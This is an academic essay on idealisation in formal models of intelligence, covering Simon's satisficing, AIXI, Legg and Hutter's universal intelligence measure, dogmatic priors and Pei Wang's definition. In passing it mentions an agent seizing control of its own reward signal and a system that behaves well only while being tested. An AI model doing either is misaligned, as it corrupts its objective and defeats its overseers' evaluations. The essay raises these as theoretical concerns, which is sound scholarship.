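# Idealisation in formal models of intelligence: what may be left out and what must be kept

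## What it is to idealise a mind

A formal model of intelligence is a mathematical description of something that reasons, learns or chooses, exact enough to prove theorems about or run on a computer. Economists, logicians, psychologists and computer scientists all build such models, and all of them simplify. An economist may leave out the chooser's moods, for example, and a logician may assume that believers never forget. Philosophers of science use the word "target" for the real thing a model represents, and they have argued for decades over how far a model can depart from its target and still teach us about it.

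Much of the argument about idealising minds concerns limits. Some of the models describe an agent whose computation is unlimited and uses no time or other resources, and some modellers also give that agent full knowledge of its situation. No person, animal or machine is like this. Defenders compare such models to mechanics without friction, where the simple case is worked out first and the complications are added later. Critics think intelligence consists mostly of coping with too little time and knowledge, so that an agent without those shortages is a model of something other than intelligence.

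### Simon's complaint against the perfect chooser

The modern dispute goes back to the American social scientist Herbert Simon and the economists' idea of "economic man". In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon listed what economists assumed about this man: he has very full, if not complete, knowledge of his surroundings, his preferences are stable and well organised, and he can calculate how high each available action will take him on his own scale of preference.

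Let A be the set of available actions and V(s) the pay-off of an outcome s. Each action a may lead to any of several outcomes, each with a probability P(s|a). Under one standard rule, the chooser picks the action with the largest sum of V(s) × P(s|a) over all the outcomes it may lead to. Simon argued that to follow this rule, an organism must list the outcomes so completely that nothing unanticipated can happen, be able to rank any two of them, attach a probability to each, and work out the sum for every action in A. He saw no evidence that people do this, or could, in choices of any complexity. He allowed that the unconscious might be a better decision-maker than the conscious mind, but nobody had shown that it was.

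A mind can be short of knowledge or short of resources. Knowledge insufficiency means facing tasks and events for which what one knows, or can represent, is not enough. For example, a man selling his house may have to accept or refuse each offer before the next one arrives, and even a faster brain would not let him work out what the next buyer will pay. Resource insufficiency means having less time and memory than the tasks at hand require. *Resource Bounded Agents*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the philosopher Christopher Cherniak's example of a person who wants to check 140 independent beliefs for consistency and has all the relevant information, but lacks the time. Checking all of the roughly 1.4 × 10^42 cases would take a very fast supercomputer 20 billion years. (The encyclopedia describes these cases as pairs of beliefs, which must be a slip, since 140 beliefs form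 only 9,730 pairs. The figure is 2^140, the number of ways in which 140 beliefs can be true or false together.)

Simon proposed making limits on computation part of the decision problem. He thought theorists should treat them like an animal's top speed, as internal constraints on what it can do. A house seller might then set an acceptable price, say $15,000, and take the first offer that reaches it. This procedure is called satisficing, and on a common reading Simon proposed it as the proper standard of rational choice rather than a second-best one. One objection is that setting a sensible threshold may take as much calculation as finding the best option.

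Simon idealised too. His simplest pay-off function has only two values, satisfactory and unsatisfactory, so it treats $16,000 and $25,000 as equally good prices for the house, although any seller would prefer $25,000. He objected to one particular false assumption, and explaining what is wrong with that assumption but not with his own requires finer distinctions.

### Omission and falsehood

The philosopher Martin Jones distinguishes two ways to omit a feature from a model, and *The Rationality Principle Idealized* (Miller, 2012) applies his distinction to models of rational agents. Abstraction means not mentioning the feature, as when a physicist describes a pendulum's swing without mentioning its colour. This introduces nothing false. Idealisation means representing the feature as absent. A physicist who calculates how a block slides down a frictionless plane is idealising, because no plane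 is frictionless and the assumption is therefore false.

Perfect recall idealises memory in the way that a frictionless plane idealises a physical surface. A theory of choice that does not mention memory abstracts from it, while one that assumes the agent remembers everything it has observed idealises it. People do not have perfect recall, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy collects some of the evidence. The psychologist George Miller estimated in 1956 that short-term memory holds about seven items, and later work puts the number nearer four. Long-term memory changes what it stores. When Frederic Bartlett had British subjects retell a story from Canadian folklore at longer and longer intervals, their versions got shorter and many replaced the canoes with boats. Logical omniscience, the assumption that an agent believes everything that follows from its beliefs, is the same kind of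 idealisation.

An abstraction sometimes depends on an idealisation, and the omitted detail may then matter once the false assumption is dropped. Jones's example is the ideal gas. Physicists assume, falsely, that the molecules do not attract one another, so they need not discuss the molecules' inner structure, although in a real gas that structure affects the attraction and through it the pressure. The same happens in theories of choice. Simon (1953), in a first draft of *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, observed that in most models of perfect rationality the agent evaluates every alternative before choosing, while people often examine alternatives one at a time. The order of examination makes no difference if evaluation takes no time or effort, so a theorist can leave it out. But when evaluation does take time or effort and the agent stops at the first good option, the order can determine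 which option it chooses.

### Two defences of a false assumption

Philosophers have offered two main justifications for idealising. Ernan McMullin gave the older one its standard formulation in 1985, calling it Galilean idealisation. A scientist makes a false assumption to keep a problem manageable and corrects it later. This correction, called de-idealisation, involves restoring the omitted or falsified feature and checking whether the result still holds.

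Luo and Chua (2026), in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, discuss McMullin's example, Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the hydrogen atom. Bohr treated the nucleus as fixed and the electron as obeying Newtonian mechanics, even though electrons in low orbits move at an appreciable fraction of the speed of light. Arnold Sommerfeld then added relativity to the model, which refined Bohr's energy levels and also yielded the fine structure of hydrogen, a small splitting of its spectral lines that physicists had observed. At low speeds, Sommerfeld's equations reduce to Bohr's. Bohr's main results therefore had not depended on ignoring relativity, and physicists had some reason to trust them.

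Knuuttila and Morgan (2019), in *Deidealization*, doubt that the procedure is usually so tidy. Modellers usually start with something simple rather than removing parts from a full picture, so they have no steps to reverse. A factor added later may also interact with existing ones and change their effects. The same worry applies to minds. An agent with a small memory has to decide what to store, which changes what it can learn, so adding a memory limit to a model may produce a different agent rather than the old one with a handicap. Luo and Chua answer that nobody has ever had the full picture, in physics or any other field, and that scientists can learn a good deal by comparing an idealised model with a somewhat less idealised one. Sommerfeld's model of the atom, for example, still treated the proton as having no parts. Their answer seems right, and it sets a lower standard that modellers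 of minds might be able to meet.

Under the other justification, the idealisation need not be corrected later. *Three Kinds of Idealization* (Weisberg, 2007) describes idealisation as deliberately introducing distortion into theories. In one kind, minimalist idealisation, the modeller keeps only the core causal factors that give rise to the phenomenon. Michael Strevens developed this idea by separating the factors that make a difference to the phenomenon from those that do not. The modeller can set the second group to zero, infinity or some other convenient value, and restoring the true values would add detail but explain nothing further. Karl Popper defended the profit-maximising firm of economic theory on somewhat similar grounds. When business people reported other motives in questionnaires, he did not think their answers necessarily counted against the theory, because he took it to be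 about the logic of their situation rather than their thoughts.

A minimalist must still argue that the neglected factor makes no difference, and this claim about the world may be false. Some philosophers would relax that requirement. Batterman (2009), in *Idealization and modeling*, argued that physicists cannot fully explain how droplets break without treating the fluid as continuous, which no fluid is, and that a complete molecular description would lose the explanation. If the unlimited agent were similarly needed to explain some feature of real minds, its lack of realism would not count against it, but its defender would have to name that feature.

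Neither defence covers everyone who writes about ideal reasoners. Physicists later add friction to their first models, but many philosophers who theorise about ideal agents treat their conclusions as final and do not think that giving the agents a realistic memory would improve those conclusions. They may be entitled to that view, but then the comparison with friction does little to justify their idealisations.

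### Three tests

Three tests come out of this debate, and they apply to any model of a mind.

An idealisation passes the relaxation test if its false assumption can be loosened step by step. Bohr's assumption about speed passes because physicists can write down a family of models ordered by how close the electron comes to the speed of light, with Bohr's at the slow end. An unlimited agent passes if someone can write down a similar family that leads up to it, ordered by computing time or memory size. Not every idealisation has such a family. Miller mentions John Norton's example of a perfectly rigid beam, in which the laws of mechanics don't determine the forces, although they do in any beam that is even slightly elastic.

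Even where the steps exist, a given conclusion may not survive them. The survival test checks whether it does. The test comes from John Earman's principle, which Luo and Chua quote, that an effect is not genuine if it disappears when the idealisation is removed. It applies to each conclusion separately. Bohr's approximate energy levels survive Sommerfeld's correction, but his conclusion that each spectral line is single does not. Asking whether a whole model is legitimate is therefore often too coarse.

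An idealisation fails the target test if it omits part of what the modeller set out to explain. A frictionless model, for example, cannot explain why a crate stays put on a gentle ramp, because friction is what holds it there. In the model the crate slides, however much the other parts are refined. Miller argues the same about the perfectly rational agent. He thinks it a useful and often indispensable idealisation in social science, except where it removes the thing to be explained. His example comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. In the first case, people receive $200 and choose between another $100 for certain and an even chance of another $200. In the second, they receive $400 and choose between handing back $100 and taking an even chance of handing back $200. In both cases they are choosing between ending up with $300 for sure and an even chance of $200 or $400.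 Yet people tend to take the sure thing in the first case and gamble in the second. An economist who assumes pure rationality has left out whatever makes them switch.

Philosophers disagree about how far to rely on these tests. Angela Potochnik holds that scientists mostly leave their idealisations unchecked and don't need to check them, and the survival test would reject a good explanation in the case of Batterman's droplets. The target test is the hardest to dismiss because it requires no calculation, only agreement about what the target is. But people don't agree about what intelligence includes. Someone who counts managing scarce time as part of intelligence will conclude that the unlimited agent fails the test, while someone who counts it as an obstacle that intelligence happens to meet will not.

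### Four purposes

What belongs to the target also depends on the model's purpose. Simon thought models of limited choosers were worth studying both to learn how people choose and to learn how they should. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* distinguishes theories that describe, theories that set a standard and theories that recommend, and uses arithmetic as an example. Peano's axioms define what counts as a correct sum, but they do not describe how children add and would make a poor lesson plan. A good lesson plan draws on both the standard and facts about the learner.

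A formal model of intelligence may serve four purposes. It may describe how some real mind works. It may set a norm for judging reasoning as good or bad. It may guide the construction of a machine, in which case it depends on facts about that machine. It may also define a word such as "intelligent" or "optimal" before anyone asks who or what the word applies to.

Simon's own example of chess shows how one idealisation fares under all four. The idealisation is a player who can follow every line of play to the end of the game without effort. This player is unobjectionable as a way of defining a won position. A position is won for White if White has a strategy that leads to victory whatever Black does, so every position is objectively won, drawn or lost, even if nobody can find the strategy that makes it so.

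The same idealisation fails the target test as a description of a chess player. Simon estimated that sixteen moves in the middle of a game, eight by each side, allow about 10^24 legal continuations. He tried his own selective procedure on two such positions and had to examine fewer than 100 lines in each. Two positions are a small sample, but the gap is so wide that this hardly matters. A psychologist wants to know how a player narrows the possibilities this much, which the unlimited player never has to do. The unlimited player also has no use for the categories into which Simon thought real players sort positions, such as "clearly won" or "won or drawn", because these reflect how far someone has managed to see.

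The result for norms is mixed. An analyst can fairly call a move a mistake because it threw away a won position, even if no human could have known. But blaming the player would be unfair, on the view that people are obliged to do only what they can. For construction, the idealisation clearly fails, because a machine that examined a billion continuations every second would need about 32 million years to get through those sixteen moves.

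## The case for modelling intelligence without limits first

Some researchers accept that nobody could build an unlimited agent but still want to study it before any limited one. They give two arguments for this order that are easy to confuse with each other.

The computer scientists Marcus Hutter and Shane Legg argue that the field should first define perfect intelligence exactly, and then look for practical systems and tests that come close to it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who researches the dangers of advanced AI, argues that someone who cannot write a program that would solve a problem on an impossibly large computer does not yet understand what kind of work the problem requires. Hutter and Legg's argument depends on limited systems approaching the unlimited one in some useful sense, while Yudkowsky's does not, because an unlimited program could show that its author understood the problem even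 if it resembled nothing anyone ever builds.

The arguments share an observation from the start of Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2007). Unlimited computing power would make perfect chess trivial, but it would not by itself produce a machine that can drive a car or survive in the wild, because nobody has defined those problems precisely. Hutter offers a model agent, AIXI, as a possible mathematical definition of the problem of artificial intelligence.

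### How AIXI chooses

AIXI and its environment take turns. In cycle t the agent picks an action a_t from a finite set, and the environment returns a percept e_t, which consists of an observation and a reward r_t between 0 and 1. The agent tries to collect as much reward as it can over a lifetime of m cycles. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) illustrates the cycle with a guessing game. A player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show, sees the coins land, and wins a dollar if the guess was right. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess one head every time, which is right half the time. With heavily biased coins another guess may be better, and the player has to discover this from the results.

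If the agent knew its environment, it would only have to calculate. Hutter treats this case first and calls it unremarkable, because the unrealistic assumption of a fully known environment removes all the difficulty. In AIXI the environment is unknown, so the agent considers every environment that a computer program could produce. These programs run on a reference machine, a universal computer that can run any program. Each program takes the agent's actions as input and prints percepts. After every cycle, the agent discards the programs that would have printed something other than what it has seen.

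Infinitely many programs always remain, and AIXI gives each of them a weight of 2^(−|p|), where |p| is the program's length in bits, so every extra bit halves the weight. This is an exact form of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits. Legg and Hutter use the example of a test question in which the taker must find the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8. The rule 2k gives 10. The rule 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits all four numbers and gives 58, but hardly anyone would choose it.

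The weights are enough to make the agent learn. Suppose only two programs still fit what the agent has observed. Under a 3-bit program, pressing the left button gives a reward of 1 and pressing the right button gives none. Under a 5-bit program, the rewards are reversed. The weights are 1/8 and 1/32, a ratio of four to one, so the agent expects a reward of 0.8 from the left button and 0.2 from the right, and it presses left. If it gets no reward, it rules out the 3-bit program and presses right next time. The mathematician Ray Solomonoff devised this way of weighting programs in the 1960s as a theory of prediction, and Hutter extended it to action.

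Acting well also takes planning. Legg and Hutter describe a playground slide where the agent earns a little by resting at the bottom, nothing by climbing, and a good deal by sliding down in the cycle after a climb. An agent that looks only at the next reward will stay at the bottom. AIXI works backwards from the end of its life. In the last cycle it would choose the action with the highest average reward, taking the average over the possible percepts. In the cycle before that, it adds to each possible reward the most it could then expect from the last cycle, and so on back to the present. The calculation therefore alternates between taking a maximum over actions and a sum over percepts:

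a_t = argmax(a_t) Σ(e_t) max(a_t+1) Σ(e_t+1) … max(a_m) Σ(e_m) [r_t + … + r_m] × Σ(p) 2^(−|p|)

The final sum covers every program p that prints e_1 to e_m when given a_1 to a_m, and "argmax" picks the action that makes the expression to its right largest.

With ten actions, ten percepts and twenty cycles to go, there are 10^40 possible futures, a very large but finite number. The sum over programs is a worse obstacle, because there are infinitely many programs and there is no general method for determining whether a program that has printed nothing so far will ever print anything. No computer of any size could finish the calculation, although Hutter also constructed a time-limited version that a computer could in principle run.

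### Scoring any agent

Legg and Hutter collected definitions of intelligence from psychologists and condensed them into one: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then turned this sentence into a formula. Let π be an agent's policy, the rule by which it picks actions, and let μ be an environment whose rewards add up to at most 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward that π can expect in μ. K(μ), the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, is the length of the shortest program that describes it. The universal intelligence of π is

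Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over all computable environments.

Three toy environments show how the sum works. In each, the agent presses "up" or "down", and the maximum reward in round k is 2^(−k). The first environment, a button, gives the maximum reward for every "up". The second gives it for every press that differs from the previous one, so it gives nothing in round 1. The third is the slide, where "up" means climb and "down" means rest, and resting gives a sixteenth of the maximum. Suppose their complexities are 2, 3 and 4 bits (these numbers are invented, and real ones would be larger). An adaptive agent starts with "up". If that press is rewarded, the agent repeats it for ever. Otherwise it alternates between "down" and "up".

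| Environment | Weight | Adaptive agent | Always "up" | Always "down" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button | 1/4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Alternation | 1/8 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Slide | 1/16 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/16 |
| Weighted sum | | 0.333 | 0.271 | 0.004 |

The true score includes infinitely many more environments, but these rows already show the effect of the formula. The adaptive agent scores higher here because it gets some reward in every environment. By the same reasoning, Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, below a very simple learning program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward. Deep Blue plays superb chess, but chess is only one environment, and it has a small weight because it is fairly complex. AIXI has the highest possible score because it maximises the quantity that Υ measures. Legg and Hutter do not claim to know how well a human would score.

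### What the model assumes and what it keeps

AIXI's most conspicuous idealisation is its unlimited computing power, but it has others. The agent remembers every percept. The environment does not change while the agent deliberates. The agent is outside the world it acts on. The true environment is always among the programs the agent considers, an assumption called realisability. Legg and Hutter defend realisability by arguing that a computer could simulate every law of standard physics. They add that even if physicists discovered a law that no computer could simulate, a computable approximation would still be accurate over a huge range of situations.

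Like economic man, AIXI has unlimited powers of calculation, but it lacks his knowledge. It begins in ignorance, learns from experience and has to act before it has learned enough, so it can make a sensible choice and still lose. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each, handing over the note whenever the player says yes. By the thirteenth note any intelligent player says yes, but this time the man shoots the player. A less intelligent player who missed the pattern might have said no and lived. Legg and Hutter still count the first player as more intelligent, because he took the action that his evidence favoured, and they weight environments by simplicity so that such choices succeed on average.

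AIXI is uncertain which environment it is in, but it can represent every environment it might be in. It therefore never has the common human problem of lacking the concept needed to make sense of a new situation.

The measure Υ assumes less than AIXI does. It leaves out how an agent works inside, which is abstraction in Martin Jones's sense, so a chess program or a person at a keyboard can also be scored. But it idealises time, because a player who takes a century over each move scores exactly as well as one who makes the same moves at once. Legg and Hutter accept this because they think resource limits don't belong in the definition. They would call even an absurdly large look-up table of prepared answers intelligent if it succeeded in enough environments. Their measure does reward learning from few observations, so it takes account of how efficiently an agent uses data but not how efficiently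 it uses computation.

### The comparison with randomness

Nobody can compute Υ, because nobody can compute K. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition does not also have to be a test, and they compare intelligence with randomness. Per Martin-Löf defined an infinite sequence of 0s and 1s as random if it has no significant regularity or, equivalently, if no program can compress it significantly. No one can check a sequence for every possible regularity, so statisticians check for many and accept that a sequence that passes may still contain a deeper pattern.

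Suppose researchers gave up the uncomputable definition of randomness and instead called a sequence random if it passed their tests. Someone could then design a sequence that followed a rule but still passed, and it would be random by definition. Legg and Hutter conclude that the right response to an uncomputable definition is to keep it and look for better tests.

They can point to one modest success, an intelligence test called the C-Test, built by the computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo. It uses a complexity measure that counts a program's running time as well as its length and that, unlike K, a computer can calculate. An easy question, with a complexity of 9, asks for the letter that follows a, d, g, j (the answer is m). Harder questions have higher complexities, and Legg and Hutter report that human test-takers produced intuitively reasonable results. But the C-Test only asks people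 to complete sequences, while Υ concerns agents whose actions change what happens next. Legg and Hutter had only proposed a test for such agents, which would generate environments at random, try the agent in each, and weight the results by the length of the environment's program.

The comparison also fails in an important way, because the choice of reference machine can greatly affect Υ but not whether an infinite sequence is random. One universal machine can run another's programs with the help of a translating program, so changing machines changes K by at most a constant. That constant makes no difference over an infinite sequence, but in Υ a ten-bit translator can change an environment's weight by a factor of about a thousand.

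### The choice of reference machine

Legg and Hutter knew that changing the reference machine could change the ranking of agents, but they expected little effect on highly intelligent agents as long as the machine was simple. Hutter described AIXI as parameter-free and as the most intelligent unbiased agent possible. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that a bad choice of machine can make AIXI fail badly.

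Their main construction starts from any policy π that a computer could follow, such as doing nothing. They describe an environment ν that behaves just as AIXI would ordinarily expect while the agent follows π, but gives no reward ever again once the agent departs from π. They then choose a reference machine on which ν has a very short program. AIXI's new prior, meaning its starting beliefs, gives a weight of 1/2 to ν and ε/2 to the old prior, where ε is a small number.

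While AIXI follows π, the environment ν and the old beliefs predict the same percepts. No observation can therefore reduce AIXI's confidence in ν, which stays at 1/(1 + ε). If ε is 0.01, AIXI remains 99 per cent sure that any departure from π would end its rewards permanently. The expected value of departing is at most ε/(1 + ε), or just under 0.01, however much reward the true environment would give. As long as AIXI expects more than 0.01 from π, it keeps following π. Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior.

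A fourth toy environment shows the effect on the scores. It gives the full reward of 2^(−k) in every round as long as the agent has only ever pressed "down", and no reward from the first "up" onwards. With a reference machine that gives this environment a one-bit program and makes all other programs one bit longer, the agent that always presses "down" scores 0.502 and the adaptive agent scores 0.167.

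Leike and Hutter prove this in general. For any reference machine used in the scoring, there is an AIXI built with another machine whose score is as close as one likes to the lowest possible. Conversely, any computable policy, including doing nothing, comes as close as one likes to the highest possible score on some version of Υ. In a game of predicting bits, a dogmatic prior can hold AIXI to a policy that is right a third of the time, so that guessing at random would do better. (AIXI escapes if it cares only about the very next reward, because later losses then cannot deter it.)

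Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. But in the class of all computable environments, every policy is Pareto optimal, so the result does not set AIXI apart. For any policy and any rival that acts differently at some point, there is a computable environment that rewards the first policy for its action where the two first differ and gives the rival no reward from then on.

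Nobody has found a satisfactory criterion for which machines are natural, and a defender of AIXI needs one to argue that the bad machines are contrived and that a natural machine would avoid the trouble. Requiring that a machine and some standard machine can each run the other's programs with only a short translator would not exclude every bad machine. By Leike and Hutter's figures, the dogmatic machine with ε at 0.01 needs only seven extra bits to run the standard machine's programs, and the standard machine needs few extra bits to run the dogmatic machine's programs whenever π is simple. The requirement also presupposes a choice of standard machine. The physicist Markus Müller tried to avoid that choice by ranking machines according to how easily they simulate one another, but the ranking he was looking for turned out not to exist.

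Several results hold whichever reference machine is chosen. Solomonoff's theory of prediction keeps its guarantee because changing the machine adds at most a constant number of mistakes. AIXI still learns to predict the consequences of what it does, although it may never find out what it would have gained by acting differently. A Bayesian agent of the same kind also ends up acting optimally if no mistake is permanent in any environment it considers and its planning horizon keeps growing. Tor Lattimore has designed a variant of AIXI that explores more and whose performance, averaged over time, approaches the best achievable with any reference machine. However, it does so by taking actions that it rates as very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous, and the standard it meets is weak, since an agent can also meet it by falling into a trap where nothing it does matters much.

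AIXI has more computing power than any physical machine could have, but it must start earning reward before it has explored, so its first beliefs can decide everything that follows. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, which may still serve as a gold standard once someone has fixed the universal Turing machine that defines its prior. Legg and Hutter's ideal is therefore precise enough for practical systems to approximate only after the starting assumptions are chosen, and choosing them is itself a large part of being intelligent.

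### Poe, Shannon and the infinite computer

This result weakens Yudkowsky's argument much less. He needs AIXI to be defined precisely enough for people to find its flaws, and Leike and Hutter could prove their theorems only because the definition left nothing vague. Legg and Hutter had themselves noticed another flaw, that a perfect agent with control over its own reward signal would give itself the maximum reward. If AIXI had been described more loosely, its defenders would have replied that the description was never meant that way.

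Yudkowsky uses the term unbounded analysis for working out how a program would behave even though running it would take a physically impossible amount of computing. He illustrates the method with the history of machine chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote an essay about the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing automaton. Poe argued, correctly, that a person was hiding inside. He also argued that no machine could play chess, and thought this could be demonstrated mathematically. He reasoned that each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the one before, so wheels and gears can carry it out, as in Charles Babbage's calculating machine. In chess, he argued, no move follows necessarily from the last, and the opponent's free choices interrupt any sequence the machine had begun.

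The main difficulty in playing chess by machine is the number of ways a game can branch. In 1950, in the first paper on computer chess, the American mathematician Claude Shannon explained how to deal with this in principle. A game is drawn after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, so the tree of all possible games is finite. A machine could score every finished game and work backwards, assuming the best move for itself on its own turns and the worst for itself on its opponent's. The tree then determines which move to make, and even a machine built from gears could find it if it had enough of them. AIXI's calculation has the same structure, except that it averages over the environment's replies, because the environment is not an opponent.

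Shannon went on to practical methods, such as looking only a few moves ahead and counting the pieces. Deep Blue's victory over the world champion, Garry Kasparov, took another 47 years and several new ideas, including alpha-beta pruning, which skips branches that cannot affect the choice of move. Yudkowsky therefore admits that someone with a solution that needs unlimited computing power may be decades away from a usable one. But Poe was in a worse position than Shannon, and Deep Blue's code would have helped him less than Shannon's outline would have. Yudkowsky's general claim is that if people cannot solve a problem even with infinite computing power, they certainly cannot solve it with less.

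The inference is sound for a single fixed problem. A program that plays winning chess on a laptop would also do so on an infinite computer, so if no program can do it on the infinite computer, none can do it on the laptop.

However, removing a limit can change the problem. If someone has fifteen seconds to write down the largest whole number they can, there is a best answer, even if it is hard to find. With unlimited time there is none, because they can always add another digit. Chess is a less extreme case because exhaustive search would solve it given unlimited time, but that search does not help a player with a clock decide which lines to examine or when to stop.

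Yudkowsky's defenders can answer by including the time limit in the problem. An infinite computer could try every program that fits on a given laptop and select the one that wins most often within the time allowed. This reply seems right, and it saves the inference, but now the person studying the agent has the unlimited computing power and the agent itself is limited.

The inference also moves from "there is no program" to "nobody can state a program", which is a different claim. Poe could not state a program for chess, yet one was possible. Developers today often obtain working programs that nobody could have written out beforehand. A developer may not know how to define the difference between pictures of cats and pictures of dogs, even with an infinite computer, but she can still collect labelled pictures and train a network by adjusting its internal numbers until its answers match the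 labels.

Yudkowsky could say that the programmer who trained the network to tell cats from dogs did have an unlimited solution, but to a different problem, that of finding the numbers that best match the labels. Whether the network also does what she wanted with new pictures is a separate question, which she can answer by trying more pictures. Yudkowsky is mainly concerned with how to build an advanced AI with good intentions, where a failed trial might do great harm and a capable system might behave well only while being tested. The lack of an unlimited solution is therefore poor evidence that nobody can build a working system, but much better evidence that nobody will be able to say why the system works or where it will fail.

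### How an unlimited solution can mislead

Yudkowsky himself warns that mistakes a test run would expose may go unnoticed for years, because nobody can run a program that needs unlimited computing power. He also warns that assuming unlimited computing power can remove the thing that made a problem confusing.

He gives the example of an agent deciding whether to build a successor, perhaps an improved version of itself, that will pursue the same goals. With unlimited computing power, the agent could simulate the successor exactly, follow every consequence of its actions and approve it if the results are good. This solution requires no insight, and because an exact simulator has to be larger than the thing it simulates, each generation would have to be smaller than the one before. In the interesting case, the agent wants a successor at least as capable as itself, so it cannot know everything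 the successor will do. It has to trust the successor on general grounds, much as Deep Blue's programmers could expect it to win without being able to predict its moves.

A better unlimited model has the agent search for a logical proof that its successor will serve its goals, however long the search takes. This agent still needs an absurd amount of computing power and is hardly more realistic than one that simulates its successor. But simulation gives the agent an exact prediction of what the successor will do, and the problem was how to trust the successor without one. The proof-searching agent still faces that problem, and when Yudkowsky described it, nobody knew how to build such an agent. Yudkowsky regards a paper that was too easy to write as a warning sign, and he advises anyone whose solution has removed the difficulty to write down what was removed and add it to the list of requirements.

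A theorist can also keep the confusing part and hide it behind a symbol. Suppose the theorist removes the barrier between AIXI and its world, so that an action might damage the agent's own hardware. The theorist could then define the value of an action as the reward expected in the usual way plus a term R, the value of everything the action does to the agent itself. The equation looks complete, but nobody can calculate R.

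Yudkowsky imagines an early programmer who makes the same mistake with chess. He plans a program around the "ideal goodness" of each move, writes the parts that draw the board and read the opponent's moves, and uses random numbers for goodness in the meantime. He doesn't discover that he does not know what goodness is until he tries to write that part. A theorist working on paper may never try to write it. To guard against this, Yudkowsky asks whether someone could write code for every term, given as much computing power as they like but no oracle that supplies the answer. AIXI falls a little short of this standard, since no finite computer could complete its sum over programs. But a computer could keep improving its estimate of that sum forever, and no one can write a program that does this for R.

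## The case that limits define intelligence

Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, defined intelligence in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019) as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". He had published a slightly longer version of this definition in 1995. Wang thinks intelligence consists of dealing with these shortages, so a theory that starts with an unlimited agent is about something else.

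A conventional program follows a procedure that its designer chose because it gives the correct result. Someone deciding whether to trust a stranger has no such procedure, and does the best they can with what they know and the time they have. Wang concluded from this contrast that correct or optimal results are the wrong standard for designing a mind, although there is still a right thing for the system to do with the knowledge and time it has.

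### Finite, busy and open to anything

For Wang, a system's knowledge is sufficient for a problem if it knows a procedure that solves the problem perfectly, and its resources are sufficient if they allow it to carry out that procedure. An intelligent system normally has to work with insufficient knowledge or resources, which Wang explains through three requirements.

The system must be finite, meaning that its speed and memory are roughly constant and that it manages them itself. Every physical machine has limited speed and memory, but few manage these resources themselves. As Wang points out in his online chapter *Intelligence under restriction*, when someone tries to save a file to a full disk, the person rather than the computer decides how to make room.

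The system must also work in real time. New tasks may arrive at any moment, even while it is busy, and a solution loses value the longer it takes. A conventional algorithm that needs three seconds has no answer after two, and its answer is no better if the user waits seven. Wang wants a system that can give an answer after two seconds and may give a better one after seven.

Finally, the system must be open to any content that reaches it in a form it can take in. A machine that reads English must cope with a sentence that contradicts its beliefs, or with a request it has no method for carrying out. Wang does not expect a machine without a camera to see.

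The last two requirements explain why he insists on "insufficient" where other writers say "limited". A pocket calculator has very limited memory and speed, but they are sufficient for everything it does because it accepts only sums it can finish. Any limited system can avoid running short in the same way, by turning down hard tasks, unless it cannot choose what arrives or when.

Wang counts Simon's work on bounded rationality as a major influence, but thinks it covers little more than finiteness. Simon and Allen Newell's program GPS, the General Problem Solver, used rules of thumb to avoid searching through every possibility, but it did not work in real time or learn better rules. Simon's example of a house seller comes closer, because the seller cannot choose when the offers arrive. But he knows what kind of thing an offer is, and nobody interrupts him with an unrelated question.

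Wang argues that a system is short of knowledge and resources when it starts a task, before it knows what the task will need. This is his reply to the objection that a system which finishes a task must have had enough of both. He also intends the requirement to describe how the system works in general. Some of its tasks will be easy, but its designer cannot count on that.

The other half of the definition is adaptation. Wang means that the system uses its past experience to predict what will happen, and divides its limited resources among unlimited demands. A single system must adapt within its own lifetime, so the evolution of a species does not qualify. If the future turns out quite unlike the past, a sensible adjustment may make things worse, but Wang still counts it as adaptive because he judges it by the experience that prompted it.

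On this definition, the opposite of intelligence is a fixed ability, which people call instinct in animals and computation in computers. A fixed routine is usually better in a stable environment because it is simpler and uses fewer resources, and neither works in a completely unpredictable one. Intelligence is useful when the environment changes, but slowly enough for experience to help.

### The argument about idealisation

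Wang does not object to false assumptions as such, and he grants that his own theory leaves out many details. His argument against the unlimited agent has three premises:

1. Every theory idealises its subject.
2. A theory that idealises away a defining feature of its subject no longer has much relevance to that subject.
3. Insufficient knowledge and resources are a defining feature of intelligence.

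He concludes that a theory of agents with sufficient knowledge and resources has little relevance to intelligence.

Few people would dispute that every theory idealises, and the second premise is a version of the target test. The argument therefore depends on the claim that shortage is a defining feature of intelligence, which Wang presents only as his own view. If he is right, the conclusion applies to much more than economic man. AIXI starts without knowledge of its environment but has unlimited computation. An ordinary chess program is short of time, but it knows the rules completely and never has to do anything except play chess.

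One could accept that intelligence involves several shortages but study them one at a time, as many researchers have. Some have given their systems a way of forgetting, to save memory. To deal with incomplete knowledge, logicians have developed "non-monotonic" logics, in which new information can overturn an earlier conclusion. Other researchers have written "anytime" algorithms, which improve their answer for as long as they run and can be stopped at any point. Each of these approaches deals with one shortage and usually assumes that there is enough of everything else.

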